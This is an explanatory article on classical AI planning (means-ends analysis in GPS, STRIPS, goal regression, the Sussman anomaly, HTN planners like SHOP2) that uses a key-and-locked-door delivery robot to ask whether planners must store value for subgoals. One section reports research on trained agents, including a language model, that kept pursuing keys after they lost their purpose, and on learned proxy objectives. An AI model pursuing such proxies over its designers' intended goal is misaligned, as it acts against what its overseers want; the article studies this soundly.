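# Planning without stored subgoal values: means-ends analysis, goal regression and hierarchical task networks

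## What a planner stores and what it works out afresh

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a program that chooses a course of action in advance. It takes a description of the present situation, a list of the available actions and a goal, and returns a series of actions that leads to the goal. It usually has to pursue intermediate goals, such as fetching a key to get through a door. Many of the planners built since the 1950s do not store how much an intermediate goal is worth. They start from the final goal, work out what each intermediate goal is useful for as they plan, and discard the answer when they finish.

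Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, suspect that training produces agents that value useful means for their own sake. This planner design at least shows that a system can use means without valuing them. How much more it shows depends on exactly what the planner stores.

### States, operators and plans

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, use the example of an office robot whose state includes which room it is in and whether somebody is still waiting for coffee. A *goal* is a condition that some states satisfy and others don't. The office robot faces uncertainty: an attempt to move to the next room might succeed only nine times in ten, and its sensors can fail to detect mail. Classical planning instead assumes that the planner has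 the full state, every action has one certain result, and success means reaching the goal. Nau (2025), in the lecture slides *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, adds that the world is finite and static, with a single actor.

An *operator* is the planner's description of an action. The usual form comes from STRIPS, a program for a Stanford Research Institute robot that moved around and pushed boxes. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, gave each operator preconditions that must hold before the action is possible, an add list of facts that the action makes true, and a delete list of facts that it may make false. Facts on neither list stay as they were. Without this convention, a planner would need a separate rule to establish that a box is still in its corner after the robot has crossed the room. STRIPS also keeps operators separate from the routines that drive the robot. The planner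 applies operators to descriptions of the world, and the robot does not move until the plan is ready.

In one example, a robot works in a row of three rooms, A, B and C. The robot and a parcel are in B, and a key is in A. The door between A and B is open, but the door between B and C is locked. The goal is to have the parcel in C. Four operators cover everything the robot can do.

| Operator | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
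|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a neighbouring room | Robot in the first room; connecting door open | Robot in the second room | Robot in the first room |
| Take an object | Robot and object in the same room | Robot holds the object | Object in that room |
| Unlock the door between B and C | Robot in B; robot holds the key | Door open | Door locked |
| Drop an object | Robot holds the object | Object in the robot's room | Robot holds the object |

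Move works in both directions, and the robot can carry both objects at once.

A *plan* is a sequence of operators that can run in order from the starting state and that leaves the goal true at the end. The shortest plan here has seven actions: move to A, take the key, move to B, unlock the door, take the parcel, move to C, drop the parcel. The robot has to drop the parcel because a parcel in its grip doesn't count as being in any room. It could take the parcel earlier, but that wouldn't shorten the plan.

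A program has to search for the plan. Forward search starts from the present state, tries every operator that applies, and does the same from each new state. Here only two operators apply at the start (move to A, take the parcel), and 66 states are reachable in total, few enough for a program to try them all. A program can't do this for larger problems because, as Boutilier and colleagues point out, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features that describe them.

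Backward search begins at the goal and looks for an operator that could produce it. The parcel can get to C only if the robot drops it there. To do that, the robot must be in C, and to get there it needs an open door. A few steps further back, the search finds that the robot needs the key. Nilsson and Fikes combined forward and backward search in STRIPS, which keeps a list of goals with the main goal at the end. Every other entry is the precondition of an operator that would help achieve the entry after it. When the first entry holds, the program applies that operator and removes the entry.

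### A model, know-how and stored worth

Suppose the robot makes deliveries every day. What could it keep from one day to the next?

The planner needs a *model* of its actions, which in the example is the table of four operators. The model records what each action requires and changes. It does not record whether it is desirable for a parcel to be in C, or for a key to be anywhere.

The robot could also keep *know-how*, stored knowledge of how to reach a goal or carry out a task, such as "to take something through a locked door, fetch the key first." Some planners rely on large collections of such recipes. Nilsson and Fikes already had the idea that STRIPS might save a solved problem as a new operator. A recipe shortens the search, but it assigns no value to having the key. The robot uses it only when some other goal requires going through the door.

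*Stored worth* is a number or ranking, kept from one run to the next, for how good a state or subgoal is to reach. Learning programs often acquire such numbers by trial and error. Suppose a program receives a reward of 1 when it drops the parcel in C, and discounts that reward by a factor of 0.9 for each action that still has to come first. After enough deliveries, it will value the starting state at about 0.53, standing in A without the key at 0.59, and standing in A with the key at 0.66. It then needs to look only one step ahead. In room A, it takes the key because doing so leads to a state with a higher value.

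Reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from reward, has its own names for these things. Dolan and Dayan's review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* lists states, actions, transitions between states, and utilities, which measure the immediate worth of a state. The learner looks for a policy, a choice of action in every state, that does best in the long run. The transitions are part of the model, the policy is a form of know-how, and stored worth is usually long-run worth.

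Looking up a value takes little computation, but according to *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, a system that relies on cached values cannot adapt to a change in its environment until it has experienced the consequences. A system that computes values from a model can adapt quickly, but its search takes a lot of computation. The delivery robot faces the same trade-off when somebody changes its goal. If the new goal is to have the parcel in A, the robot only needs to take the parcel, move to A and drop it. Its stored values, however, still rank having the key in hand above having it on the floor. A program with only the model would plan again from the new goal, and its plan would not involve the key.

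Psychologists test animals for a similar difference by training a rat to follow a path to food and then letting it eat until the food loses its appeal. According to studies reviewed in *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing*, moderately trained rats adapt, whereas overtrained rats keep following the path. The overtrained rats evidently don't work out the path from what the food is worth to them now, but the test can't distinguish between reliance on a stored value for each step and a routine with no value attached.

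A planner can use numbers without storing the value of any subgoal. Nilsson and Fikes intended STRIPS to choose which part of the search to work on next using an evaluation function, based on factors such as the number of goals remaining on the list. The program computes each estimate from the goals of the current run and has no use for it afterwards. The formula persists, but it counts goals of any kind, so it would treat a key and a bucket alike. When the goal changes, the program computes new estimates at once, whereas a stored value changes only with further learning.

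A planner that has only the operators works out afresh on each delivery why it needs the key: the parcel can't be in C unless the robot gets to C, the robot can't get there through a locked door, and unlocking the door takes the key. The program can check each of these steps against the present state. A robot that runs on stored values gets the key because of a number from earlier deliveries, and the circumstances that produced that number may have changed since. Both robots go to A and pick up the key, so someone watching one ordinary delivery could not tell which was which.

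### Means and ends

A *terminal goal* is a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one that it pursues only because it helps achieve another goal. In the delivery problem, getting the parcel to C is a terminal goal and having the key is an instrumental one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts anything that may help bring about an end as a means, including an act that fulfils a precondition for it, as fetching the key does here. A reason to pursue an end is generally also a reason to take the means, but not always. Suppose a doctor is sure to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve the pain. Drug 2 would neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it into a third drug that also relieves the pain. Giving Drug 2 would help cause the relief, but there seems to be no reason to give it, since the relief would come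 anyway. The key is a necessary means while the door is locked, but fetching it becomes superfluous, like giving Drug 2, once somebody else has opened the door.

According to Arbital's short reference article *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an event's terminal value stays the same whatever happens later, while its instrumental value depends on its expected future. Adding up instrumental values makes no sense, because having the key, opening the door and arriving in C would each count the same delivery again.

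In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, someone pockets the car keys to drive to the supermarket for chocolate, hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate there, and takes the keys back out. Yudkowsky then sketches a minimal decision system with four parts: outcomes, actions, a utility for each outcome, and the probability that each action leads to each outcome. This system has no instrumental values. They appear only when a system has to find long plans efficiently, because a condition that regularly leads to the goal makes a convenient target. On this account, instrumental value is a computational shortcut, and a sensible agent drops it wherever the regularity fails.

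### The worry about trained agents

A trained agent might still store subgoal values, even though a planner can work without them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers a learned system that itself searches for ways to satisfy some objective. If that objective is the one its trainers used, the system has to infer during each run which things around it serve the objective. This inference takes computation and can go wrong. Training can remove the need for it by building in proxies, which are stand-ins that usually go along with the real objective. In the paper's example from evolution, a child that cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain gives the child a reason to avoid stubbing its toe with much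 less computation.

The worry for the delivery robot is that training may favour an agent that stores the value of having keys, because working out the key's use afresh takes a lot of computation. Such an agent may go on collecting keys when they no longer open anything. Hubinger and colleagues expect the pressure towards storing such values to grow with the complexity of the environment, and they suggest that penalising slow computation could add to it. They add that the saving in computation is worthwhile only if the link between proxy and objective is fairly stable.

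*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show that a small confusion of means with ends can do great damage. The agent spends a long time in a common state before it can reach the means state. Passing through the means state gives a reward of −1, and the end state beyond it gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state. If a faulty reward function instead assigns M/20 to the means state, an agent can collect M/20 at every step by staying there. This is more than it could average by going for the end state, which it can reach only rarely. But its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

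The general version concerns a faulty reward equal to (1 − β)r + βV\*, up to scaling and an added constant, where r is the true reward, V\* is the long-run value of a state under the best policy, and β measures the confusion. For any fixed positive lower bound on β, however small, the best policy for the faulty reward ends at the means once M is large enough and the end is hard enough to revisit. The theorem is about reward functions, though, and an agent with a correct reward function could still store the value of means. The theorem gives a reason to care about the confusion but doesn't establish how often training produces it.

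Trained agents have gone after useless keys. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where opening a chest used up a key and only opening chests earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. It may have done this because it had stored a value for keys, since the training method includes a component that learns how valuable each situation is. But in another of their games, the agent did not follow those learned values. It ran straight past the wall where they peaked every time it got there. A learned routine for gathering keys would explain the maze result about as well as stored value.

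*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the parcel problem. GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, moved through a grid one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. It looks as if the model kept treating the key as a subgoal after the key had lost its purpose. But the model could equally have worked out afresh what to do and made a mistake, since the prompt had explained what keys and doors do and the model may have misjudged whether it needed a key.

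Symbolic planners avoid this ambiguity because they represent states and operators as explicit statements. Anyone can inspect the program to see what persists between runs and whether a number is attached to the key. They can also unlock the door or change the goal and trace which subgoals disappear. The argument of Hubinger and colleagues depends on how much computation it takes to derive subgoals afresh, which can be measured, for instance, by the number of states a program has to search. These advantages depend on the simplifications of classical planning. In the delivery problem, somebody has written the operators by hand, and the world does not change while the program searches. A trained agent has to learn its model from experience, and it stores its model, know-how and subgoal values together in unlabelled numerical weights.

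## Means-ends analysis and goal regression

A planner given the goal "parcel in C" must derive the subgoal "fetch the key". *Means-ends analysis*, the older method, chooses an operator that reduces a difference between the present state and the goal, then makes the operator's unmet preconditions into subgoals. *Goal regression* works out which conditions must hold before an action so that the goal holds after it. Both need only a goal and some knowledge of the operators, and neither needs a stored value for having the key. But means-ends analysis usually takes one subgoal at a time, so a planner that relies on it may achieve one subgoal and then have to undo it. Regression keeps all the outstanding conditions together, which avoids many such mistakes, though the search can waste a lot of effort in other ways.

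### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957 to study problem solving, both in general and in people. It grew out of their Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems in symbolic logic. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) reports that the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, about half of them in less than a minute each. The best exhaustive method they could devise would have needed hundreds or thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes. A useful program therefore had to be selective about what it tried, and GPS chose by looking at how the current state still differed from the goal.

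Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, gave an early account of GPS, but the published papers covered only its top-level organisation. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, set out the inner workings of one version in detail. This version has three types of goal:

- A *transform* goal is to turn one object into another. An object might be a logical formula or an arrangement of people on two river banks.
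- A *reduce* goal is to remove a particular difference between two objects.
- An *apply* goal is to apply a particular operator to an object.

GPS pursues each type of goal by creating further goals. For a transform goal, it compares the two objects part by part. If it finds a difference, it creates a goal to reduce that difference, then a new transform goal that starts from the result. For a reduce goal, it looks for a relevant operator and creates a goal to apply it. For an apply goal, it compares the object with the operator's conditions and creates a reduce goal for any mismatch.

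Newell's demonstration problem is to turn the formula "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". R is in the wrong position, so a rule swaps the two sides of the "and". The formula still has an "implies" where the target has an "or", so another rule rewrites "not-P implies Q" as "P or Q". Swapping P and Q then produces the target. Each intermediate formula is useful only because it is closer to this particular target, and there would be no reason to make the first swap if the target had R on the left.

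GPS finds a relevant operator in a *table of connections*, which lists the operators worth trying for each kind of difference, in the order to try them. For the delivery robot, the table would list drop for "object in the wrong room", move for "robot in the wrong room", take for "object not in the robot's grip", and unlock for "door locked". GPS uses each difference found in the comparison only as a label for looking up operators.

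GPS also orders the differences by difficulty. When a comparison finds more than one difference, the ordering can determine which is most important. It also determines whether a new subgoal is worth pursuing. Newell reasoned that a subgoal should be easier than the goal it serves, since it solves only part of the problem. GPS therefore gives each reduce goal a "value" based on the kind of difference and, in logic, on how deep in the formula the difference lies. It compares a new reduce goal with a nearby earlier one and goes ahead only if the new one is easier. Newell had three formulas for combining depth and kind of difference. Each came from experience with particular problems, and none seemed appreciably better than the others.

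GPS can return to a goal it has rejected. When it has run out of other options, it can use the values of its unfinished goals to choose the best one and pursue it, regardless of why it dropped that goal before.

### What the programmer supplied

The programmer supplied everything specific to a kind of task: the operators, the routine that detects differences, the table of connections and the difficulty ordering. The core of GPS, which contained the three types of goal and the methods for pursuing them, took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, and the material for logic added another 2,100. Besides logic, the only finished task in the version Newell describes was the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals.

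Newell also describes what a programmer would need to add trigonometry: new operators, a new table of connections, a new difficulty ordering and new routines for reading and printing formulas. One of the operators, which simplifies expressions, had taken about 200 instructions in an earlier version. The programmer could use the comparison routine for logic at first. Newell admits that trigonometry is an easy example because it is so similar to logic, and that adding any task still required an intimate knowledge of how GPS worked. GPS could derive subgoals for a new problem by itself, but only after a person had specified which operators deal with which differences.

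The difficulty ordering resembles stored worth in that it persists from one run to the next and influences which subgoals GPS pursues. But it ranks differences by how hard they are to remove, so Newell's word "value" is a little misleading here. A high rank for "key not in the robot's grip" means that GPS should deal with this difference before easier ones when it arises. If no operator in the plan needs the key, GPS never compares the robot's grip with a condition that includes the key, so the difference never arises and the ranking has no effect.

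A ranking can still be wrong for a particular problem. Suppose the programmer ranks the delivery robot's differences by kind. To get the robot into C, GPS has to unlock the door. For that it needs the key, and to get the key it has to move the robot to A. Each subgoal should be easier than the one before, but "robot in the wrong room" comes up both before and after "door locked", so no ranking by kind can satisfy the rule. GPS would at first reject the trip to A. The programmer could avoid this by treating "robot not in C" and "robot not in A" as separate differences and ranking the trip to C as harder. That ranking is right for this building but wrong for one where the locked door leads to A and the key is in C. It also requires the programmer to work out part of the plan in advance. An unsuitable ranking can make GPS waste time or miss a solution, but it can't make GPS collect keys that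 serve no goal.

During a run, every subgoal keeps a link to the goal that created it. Newell explains that GPS needs this link because only the goal above a subgoal contains the information about how to use its result. If GPS picks up an abandoned subgoal from elsewhere in the tree and achieves it, it has to return to the goal that created that subgoal and continue from there.

GPS created these links during a run. Typically, the programmer loaded the system from tape, made any lasting changes, saved the updated system and only then started GPS on a problem. GPS created its goals and their values after the save, so the saved system did not contain them.

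GPS can also derive new goals while it works on a problem. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, six people have to cross a river in a two-person boat, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. Newell reports that people working on the puzzle often remembered only the starting position, the current one and the previous one. To imitate them, he gave GPS a mode in which, after making a move, it sets up a new transform goal from the current position to the final one.

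### Two orders for the parcel

The method of GPS can be applied by hand to the delivery problem. The parcel is in room B, and the goal is to have it in room C. The operator drop puts an object in a room, so GPS creates the goal of applying drop in room C. Applying drop there requires the robot to be in C and to hold the parcel, and neither is true yet.

Suppose GPS works on "robot in C" first. The operator is move, which needs an open door. Unlock would open it but requires the robot to hold the key. To take the key, the robot has to be in A, and it can go there immediately. So the robot moves to A, takes the key, moves back to B, unlocks the door and moves to C. GPS now turns to the other precondition, holding the parcel. The parcel is in B, so the robot moves back there and takes it. The robot is then no longer in C, so GPS has to achieve that precondition again. The robot moves to C and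 drops the parcel, for a total of nine actions.

If GPS works on "robot holds parcel" first, the robot takes the parcel immediately, since both are in B. It then moves to A, takes the key, moves to B, unlocks the door, moves to C and drops the parcel, for a total of seven actions.

The robot keeps its grip on the parcel when it moves, but it has to leave C to fetch the parcel. Subgoals are *serializable* if a planner can achieve them in some order without undoing earlier ones. The two preconditions of drop are serializable, but the planner has to find the right order. In GPS, the difficulty ordering could provide it. If the programmer ranks "parcel not in the robot's grip" above "robot not in C", GPS fetches the parcel first. With the opposite ranking, it makes the detour.

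Both plans involve the key because the robot has to open a door on the way to C. GPS's mistake in the longer plan is how it combines this line of subgoals with the other one.

### How STRIPS finds relevant operators

STRIPS, the robot planner described earlier, also searches by means-ends analysis. Fikes and Nilsson recall that Fikes came to the Stanford Research Institute from Carnegie Mellon in 1969, steeped in the GPS tradition. They combined means-ends analysis with automatic theorem proving.

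STRIPS uses a theorem prover to try to derive a goal from the description of the current state. If the proof succeeds, the goal already holds. If it fails, the unfinished proof serves as the "difference", and an operator is relevant if its effects would allow the proof to continue. In an example from Nilsson and Fikes, a robot at location a has to get to location b. The prover can't show that the robot is at b, but the operator for going from any location m to b would add that fact. Its precondition, that the robot is at m, becomes the new subgoal. The prover can prove this by setting m to a, so STRIPS applies the operator for going from a to b.

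STRIPS doesn't need a table of connections. In GPS, a person had to state that unlocking is the thing to do about a locked door. STRIPS can get this information from the unlock operator, which has "door open" on its add list, and can get the need for a key from the operator's preconditions. The programmer has to describe what each action requires and changes, but not what it is good for.

STRIPS can also consider both orders for the parcel. The proof that drop is possible lacks two facts, so both move and take are relevant, and each starts its own branch of the search. The evaluation function affects which branch reaches the goal first, but the factors that Nilsson and Fikes list for it do not include the number of actions in the plan so far. STRIPS stops when it reaches a state that satisfies the main goal, so it might return the plan with nine actions.

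Because STRIPS applies each chosen operator to a full state description as soon as the operator's preconditions hold, it considers only states that the robot could reach. However, it fixes the early actions of a branch before checking everything that the later ones require.

### Regressing a goal through an action

Richard Waldinger developed goal regression as a method for constructing plans in 1977. Suppose G is a set of conditions that must hold after an action *a*. The conditions that must hold before it are

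G′ = (G − add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*)

where add(*a*) is the action's add list and pre(*a*) is its set of preconditions. In words, remove from G whatever the action makes true, and put in whatever the action requires. A planner may use *a* in this way only if *a* adds at least one condition in G and deletes none of them. An action that adds nothing in G doesn't help, and an action that deletes a condition in G would leave the goal unsatisfied. Every other condition in G must already hold before the action, since the action won't bring it about.

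The table below applies the rule to the seven-action plan, starting from the last action. The robot must be in C to drop the parcel there, so being in C counts as a precondition. The table leaves out the door between A and B, which is always open.

| Working back through | What must hold just before it |
|---|---|
| (The goal itself) | Parcel in C |
| 7. Drop the parcel in C | Robot holds parcel; robot in C |
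| 6. Move from B to C | Robot holds parcel; robot in B; door open |
| 5. Take the parcel in B | Parcel in B; robot in B; door open |
| 4. Unlock the door | Parcel in B; robot in B; robot holds key |
| 3. Move from A to B | Parcel in B; robot in A; robot holds key |
| 2. Take the key in A | Parcel in B; robot in A; key in A |
| 1. Move from B to A | Parcel in B; robot in B; key in A |

The last row describes the starting state, so the planner can stop and carry out the actions in reverse order, from 1 to 7.

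"Robot holds key" first appears when the planner works back through unlocking the door. It remains one step further back and then disappears, because taking the key in A makes it true. The table therefore shows that the robot needs the key only to unlock the door.

The table also shows how far each set of conditions is from the goal. If a robot is in A holding the key and the parcel is in B, it has five actions left. That figure is a computed estimate and applies only to this goal. Planners can use the same backward calculation to find state values when they need them.

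If the door were already open, the starting state would satisfy the row for action 5. A planner that tries short plans first would stop there and return the plan of taking the parcel, moving to C and dropping it. Another branch of the search might have worked back through unlock and added the key as a condition, but the returned plan wouldn't involve the key.

The plan doesn't involve the key either if the parcel has to go to A. Before the robot drops the parcel in A, it must be in A and hold the parcel. Before it moves to A, it must be in B and hold the parcel. Before it takes the parcel in B, both of them must be in B, and they already are, so the plan is complete with three actions. A search that tries short plans first finds this plan before it generates any set of conditions that includes the key, although the operators and the locked door are the same and only the goal has changed.

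Regression also shows why the nine-action plan is clumsy. The robot must be in C and hold the parcel when it drops it. Suppose the planner puts "take the parcel in B" just before the drop. Taking the parcel doesn't move the robot to C, so the robot would already have to be in C, but it would also have to be in B to reach the parcel, and it can't be in both rooms. Working forwards, GPS gets the robot to C before it deals with the parcel, and then has to send the robot back. With regression, the planner considers both requirements together while it is still choosing the order of the actions.

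### The Sussman anomaly

For some pairs of subgoals, neither order works well. The standard example is the *Sussman anomaly*, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. A robot can move three coloured blocks, one at a time. It can move a block only if nothing is on top of it, and can put it on the table or on another block that has nothing on top. At the start, the blue block is on the red one, and the red and green blocks are on the table. The goal is to have red on green and green on blue.

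A planner that starts with the goal "red on green" moves blue to the table and puts red on green. It then needs to put green on blue, but it can't move green while red is on top. It moves red to the table, puts green on blue and puts red on green again, for a total of five actions.

Starting with "green on blue" is worse, because it takes seven actions. The planner puts green on blue, which leaves red at the bottom of the pile. To get at red, it moves green and then blue to the table, then puts red on green. Green is no longer on blue, so the planner moves red to the table, puts green back on blue and finally puts red on green.

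Three actions are enough: move blue to the table, put green on blue, and put red on green. Moving blue to the table is a step towards "red on green" because it frees the red block. The planner then has to interleave the two subgoals, leaving "red on green" unfinished while it achieves "green on blue" and then coming back to it. A GPS-style difficulty ordering wouldn't help much here. Both subgoals involve a block in the wrong place, so a ranking by kind of difference would rank them equally, and a finer ranking could only choose between two bad orders.

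Waldinger's approach repairs a plan by moving a subgoal to an earlier point in it. Suppose the planner already has a two-action plan for "red on green", which moves blue to the table and then puts red on green. If it added an action for "green on blue" at the end, it would have to take red off green first, so it regresses "green on blue" through the last action instead. Putting red on green neither adds nor deletes "green on blue", so it is enough to achieve "green on blue" just before that action and leave it alone afterwards. At that point blue is on the table and nothing is on top of green, so one extra action achieves the subgoal and completes the three-action plan.

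A planner can also regress both subgoals together from the start:

| Working back through | What must hold just before it |
|---|---|
| (The goal itself) | Red on green; green on blue |
| 3. Move red from the table onto green | Green on blue; red on table; red clear; green clear |
| 2. Move green from the table onto blue | Red on table; green on table; all three blocks clear |
| 1. Move blue from red to the table | Red on table; green on table; blue on red; blue clear; green clear |

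A block is clear if nothing is on top of it. The last row again describes the starting state.

If "put green on blue" is the final action, red must already be on green, but green must also be clear. No arrangement of blocks satisfies both conditions, so the planner can discard that order immediately. It finds the interleaving because it works out how to put red on green while "green on blue" is still on its list of goals. It needs no prior information that the two subgoals interfere, and it stores nothing about either of them for later problems.

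### What backward search costs

Both tables show only the line of search that succeeded. A real search also has to consider the other actions that pass the test. When the robot must be in C and hold the parcel, the rule allows four previous actions. The useful one is moving from B to C. The other three are taking the parcel in A, in B or in C. Taking it in A or B would require the robot to be in two rooms at once. Taking it in C would require the parcel to be in C already, which was the goal.

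The regression rule doesn't exclude any of these impossible sets of conditions. No single operator specifies that a robot can't be in two rooms, even though no sequence of operators will put it in both. A planner that lacks this information may keep working back from impossible conditions. From "robot in B and robot in C", for instance, it can go back to "robot in A and robot in C", and from there to "robot in B and robot in C" again. It needs an additional rule to recognise such sets. Nilsson and Fikes give an example for STRIPS, a logical formula stating that an object in one place is not in a different place.

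Other sets of conditions can be satisfied but are pointless to pursue. In one branch of the search, the robot fetches the key from room C, which is behind the door the key is supposed to unlock, so the door must already be open. A planner can catch cases like this by checking whether a new set contains every condition of a set it has already found. Any state that satisfies the new set also satisfies the earlier one, so the extra steps are unnecessary.

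Forward search has the opposite weakness. It never considers an unreachable state, but it tries many actions irrelevant to the goal. Suppose there is also a bucket in room B, and the robot can carry all three objects at once. The number of reachable states rises from 66 to 246, since each object can be in several places. The bucket makes no difference to backward search. No operator that moves the parcel, the robot or the door has a precondition about the bucket, so it never appears in a set of conditions.

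How much work backward search takes depends heavily on how many conditions the planner must track at once. The delivery problem has twelve relevant facts: three possible locations each for the robot, the parcel and the key, two facts about what the robot is holding, and whether the door is open. These allow 4,096 combinations, many more than the 66 reachable states. But the successful line of search never has more than three conditions at once, and only 298 non-empty sets are that small. With 100 facts, there are about 167,000 sets of up to three conditions and about 1.3 billion sets of up to six. For a fixed limit of *k* conditions, the number of sets grows roughly as the *k*th power of the number of facts. A planner won't visit all of them, but these counts suggest how quickly the search can grow when many conditions interact. The number of conditions also affects how large a neural network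 must be to plan in this way.

The blocks problem needs five conditions, although its plan is less than half as long as the robot's. The length of a plan is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to find by regression. A long errand may involve only two or three conditions at a time, and a short plan can be hard to find if every action could undo what another has achieved.

Stored results can cut the search without giving any subgoal a value. Newell and colleagues tested this with the Logic Theorist. When it had all the chapter's earlier theorems in memory, it found a one-step proof of Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. When it had only the axioms, it failed to find a proof. They then gave it the axioms and one helpful earlier theorem, and it found a three-step proof after fifteen minutes. The stored theorems worked much like a macro-operator, which is a sequence of actions that a planner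 keeps and reuses as a single action.

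## Hierarchical task networks and their stored methods

The Logic Theorist saved time by reusing theorems. Planners based on *hierarchical task networks* (HTNs) reuse know-how on a much larger scale. People write recipes for the usual ways of doing each kind of job, and the planner selects from them and adapts them to the problem. This can save an enormous amount of search, but a recipe may not record why a subgoal is needed. Goal regression derives the need for a key from the goal and the operators, whereas an HTN planner may include the trip for the key simply because a recipe lists it.

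### Tasks, methods and task networks

A *task* is an activity to carry out. A *primitive task*, such as taking the key, needs one operator. A *compound task*, such as delivering a parcel, is too big for one operator, so the planner breaks it down using a *method*, a stored rule that names a task, the preconditions under which the rule applies and the subtasks that replace the task. A *task network* is a set of tasks with constraints, usually on their order.

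Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, give the example of a trip from Washington to Las Vegas. The network's four tasks are to go to Las Vegas, get rich, see a show and go home. The traveller can add the constraint that getting rich comes before the show. A method might replace the task of going to Las Vegas with renting a car and driving there.

An HTN problem has a starting state, operators, methods and, usually in place of a goal, an initial task network. A solution is a sequence of actions that can run from the starting state and that the planner can reach by replacing compound tasks until none are left. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC*, by Behnke, Höller and colleagues, compares this to a grammar, whose rules expand a sentence into phrases until only words remain.

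Three methods are enough for the delivery robot. In practice, the author would use variables instead of particular rooms and objects.

| Task | Preconditions | Subtasks, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel to C | Robot and parcel in B; door locked; key in A | Fetch the key; return to B; unlock the door; take the parcel; move to C; drop the parcel |
| Deliver the parcel to C | Robot and parcel in B; door open | Take the parcel; move to C; drop the parcel |
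| Fetch the key | Robot in B; key in A | Move to A; take the key |

The initial network contains one task, delivering the parcel to C. Since the door is locked, the planner replaces this task with the six subtasks in the top row. Five of them are primitive ("return to B" is a move). Fetching the key is compound, so the planner replaces it with moving to A and taking the key. The result is the same seven-action plan as before, and the planner never has to choose between methods. It generates only seven new states of the 66 the robot can reach.

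The methods also limit which plans the planner can find. If the key were in B, five actions would be enough to deliver the parcel, and both forward search and regression could find them. But none of the three methods would apply, so the HTN planner would fail.

A method's author sometimes wants such a limit. Erol and colleagues consider a person who has to be in New York but has no driving licence. A STRIPS-style planner might have the person learn to drive first. An HTN method for driving there can rule this out by requiring that the traveller already has a licence.

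### How SHOP2 builds a plan

SHOP2, short for Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner 2, is an HTN planner from the University of Maryland. Nau, Au and colleagues (2003), in *SHOP2*, set out its procedure. The planner starts with a state, a task network and an empty plan, and repeats the following steps:

1. If no tasks are left, return the plan.
2. Choose a task that does not have to wait for any other remaining task.
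3. If the task is primitive, find an operator for it whose preconditions hold in the current state. Add the action to the plan, update the state and remove the task.
4. If the task is compound, find a method for it whose preconditions hold in the current state. Replace the task with the method's subtasks, which take over its place in the order, and work on one of them next.

When no operator or method fits, SHOP2 uses depth-first backtracking, returning to its most recent choice that has an untried alternative and continuing from there. Suppose that A contains two keys, only one of which fits the door, and that the method for fetching a key accepts either. If SHOP2 chose the wrong key, it would add steps to its plan for going to A, taking the key and returning to B before finding that the unlock operator doesn't apply. It would then go back to the choice of key, restore the state from that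 point and try the other one. The robot hasn't moved yet, so the mistake only adds computation.

After SHOP2 applies a method, it must work on one of the new subtasks next, because the method's preconditions must still hold when the method's first action begins. Nau and colleagues give an example with two packages and two trucks. The method for transporting a package checks that a truck is available, and a later subtask reserves it. If SHOP2 turned to the other package between the check and the reservation, it could assign the same truck to both.

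SHOP2 chooses actions in the order the robot will carry them out. By the time it considers unlocking the door, it has already chosen the three earlier actions and applied them to the state, which now has the robot in B with the key. *Generating Project Networks* (Tate, 1977) describes NONLIN, an HTN planner that instead orders actions only when it has a reason to. An unfinished NONLIN plan may not determine whether a fact holds at a given point, because an action that affects the fact could still end up before or after that point.

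Because the planner knows the current state, a method's preconditions can easily include calculations. *Applications of SHOP and SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a traveller with $20 who wants to get to a park eight miles away. The method for walking applies only up to two miles. The method for taking a taxi requires enough cash for the fare, which is $1.50 plus 50 cents a mile, or $5.50 here. The planner can check this because it knows how much money the traveller has at that point in the plan.

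SHOP2's predecessor, SHOP, also plans in execution order but requires a fixed order for all subtasks. A robot with two parcels to deliver would have to complete one delivery before starting the other, unless it had a separate method for pairs of parcels. SHOP2 can leave the order of subtasks partly open and interleave the two deliveries.

### Why methods cut the search

If a plan has twelve steps and the planner has ten choices at each step, there are 10¹² possible sequences. A program that checked a million sequences per second would need more than eleven days to check them all. If a method divides the job into four independent segments of three steps, each segment has 10³ sequences. The planner then has to check at most 4,000 sequences, which would take the same program four milliseconds.

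This holds only if the segments do not interfere. If a choice in one segment can spoil another, the planner may have to try every combination of segment plans, which is again 1,000⁴, or 10¹². The Sussman anomaly is a small example of such interference.

A good method reduces interference because its author has already thought about the order of the subtasks. The delivery method has the robot take the parcel before moving to C, which rules out the nine-action detour that GPS can make. According to Nau and colleagues, such knowledge can reduce planning time from exponential to polynomial.

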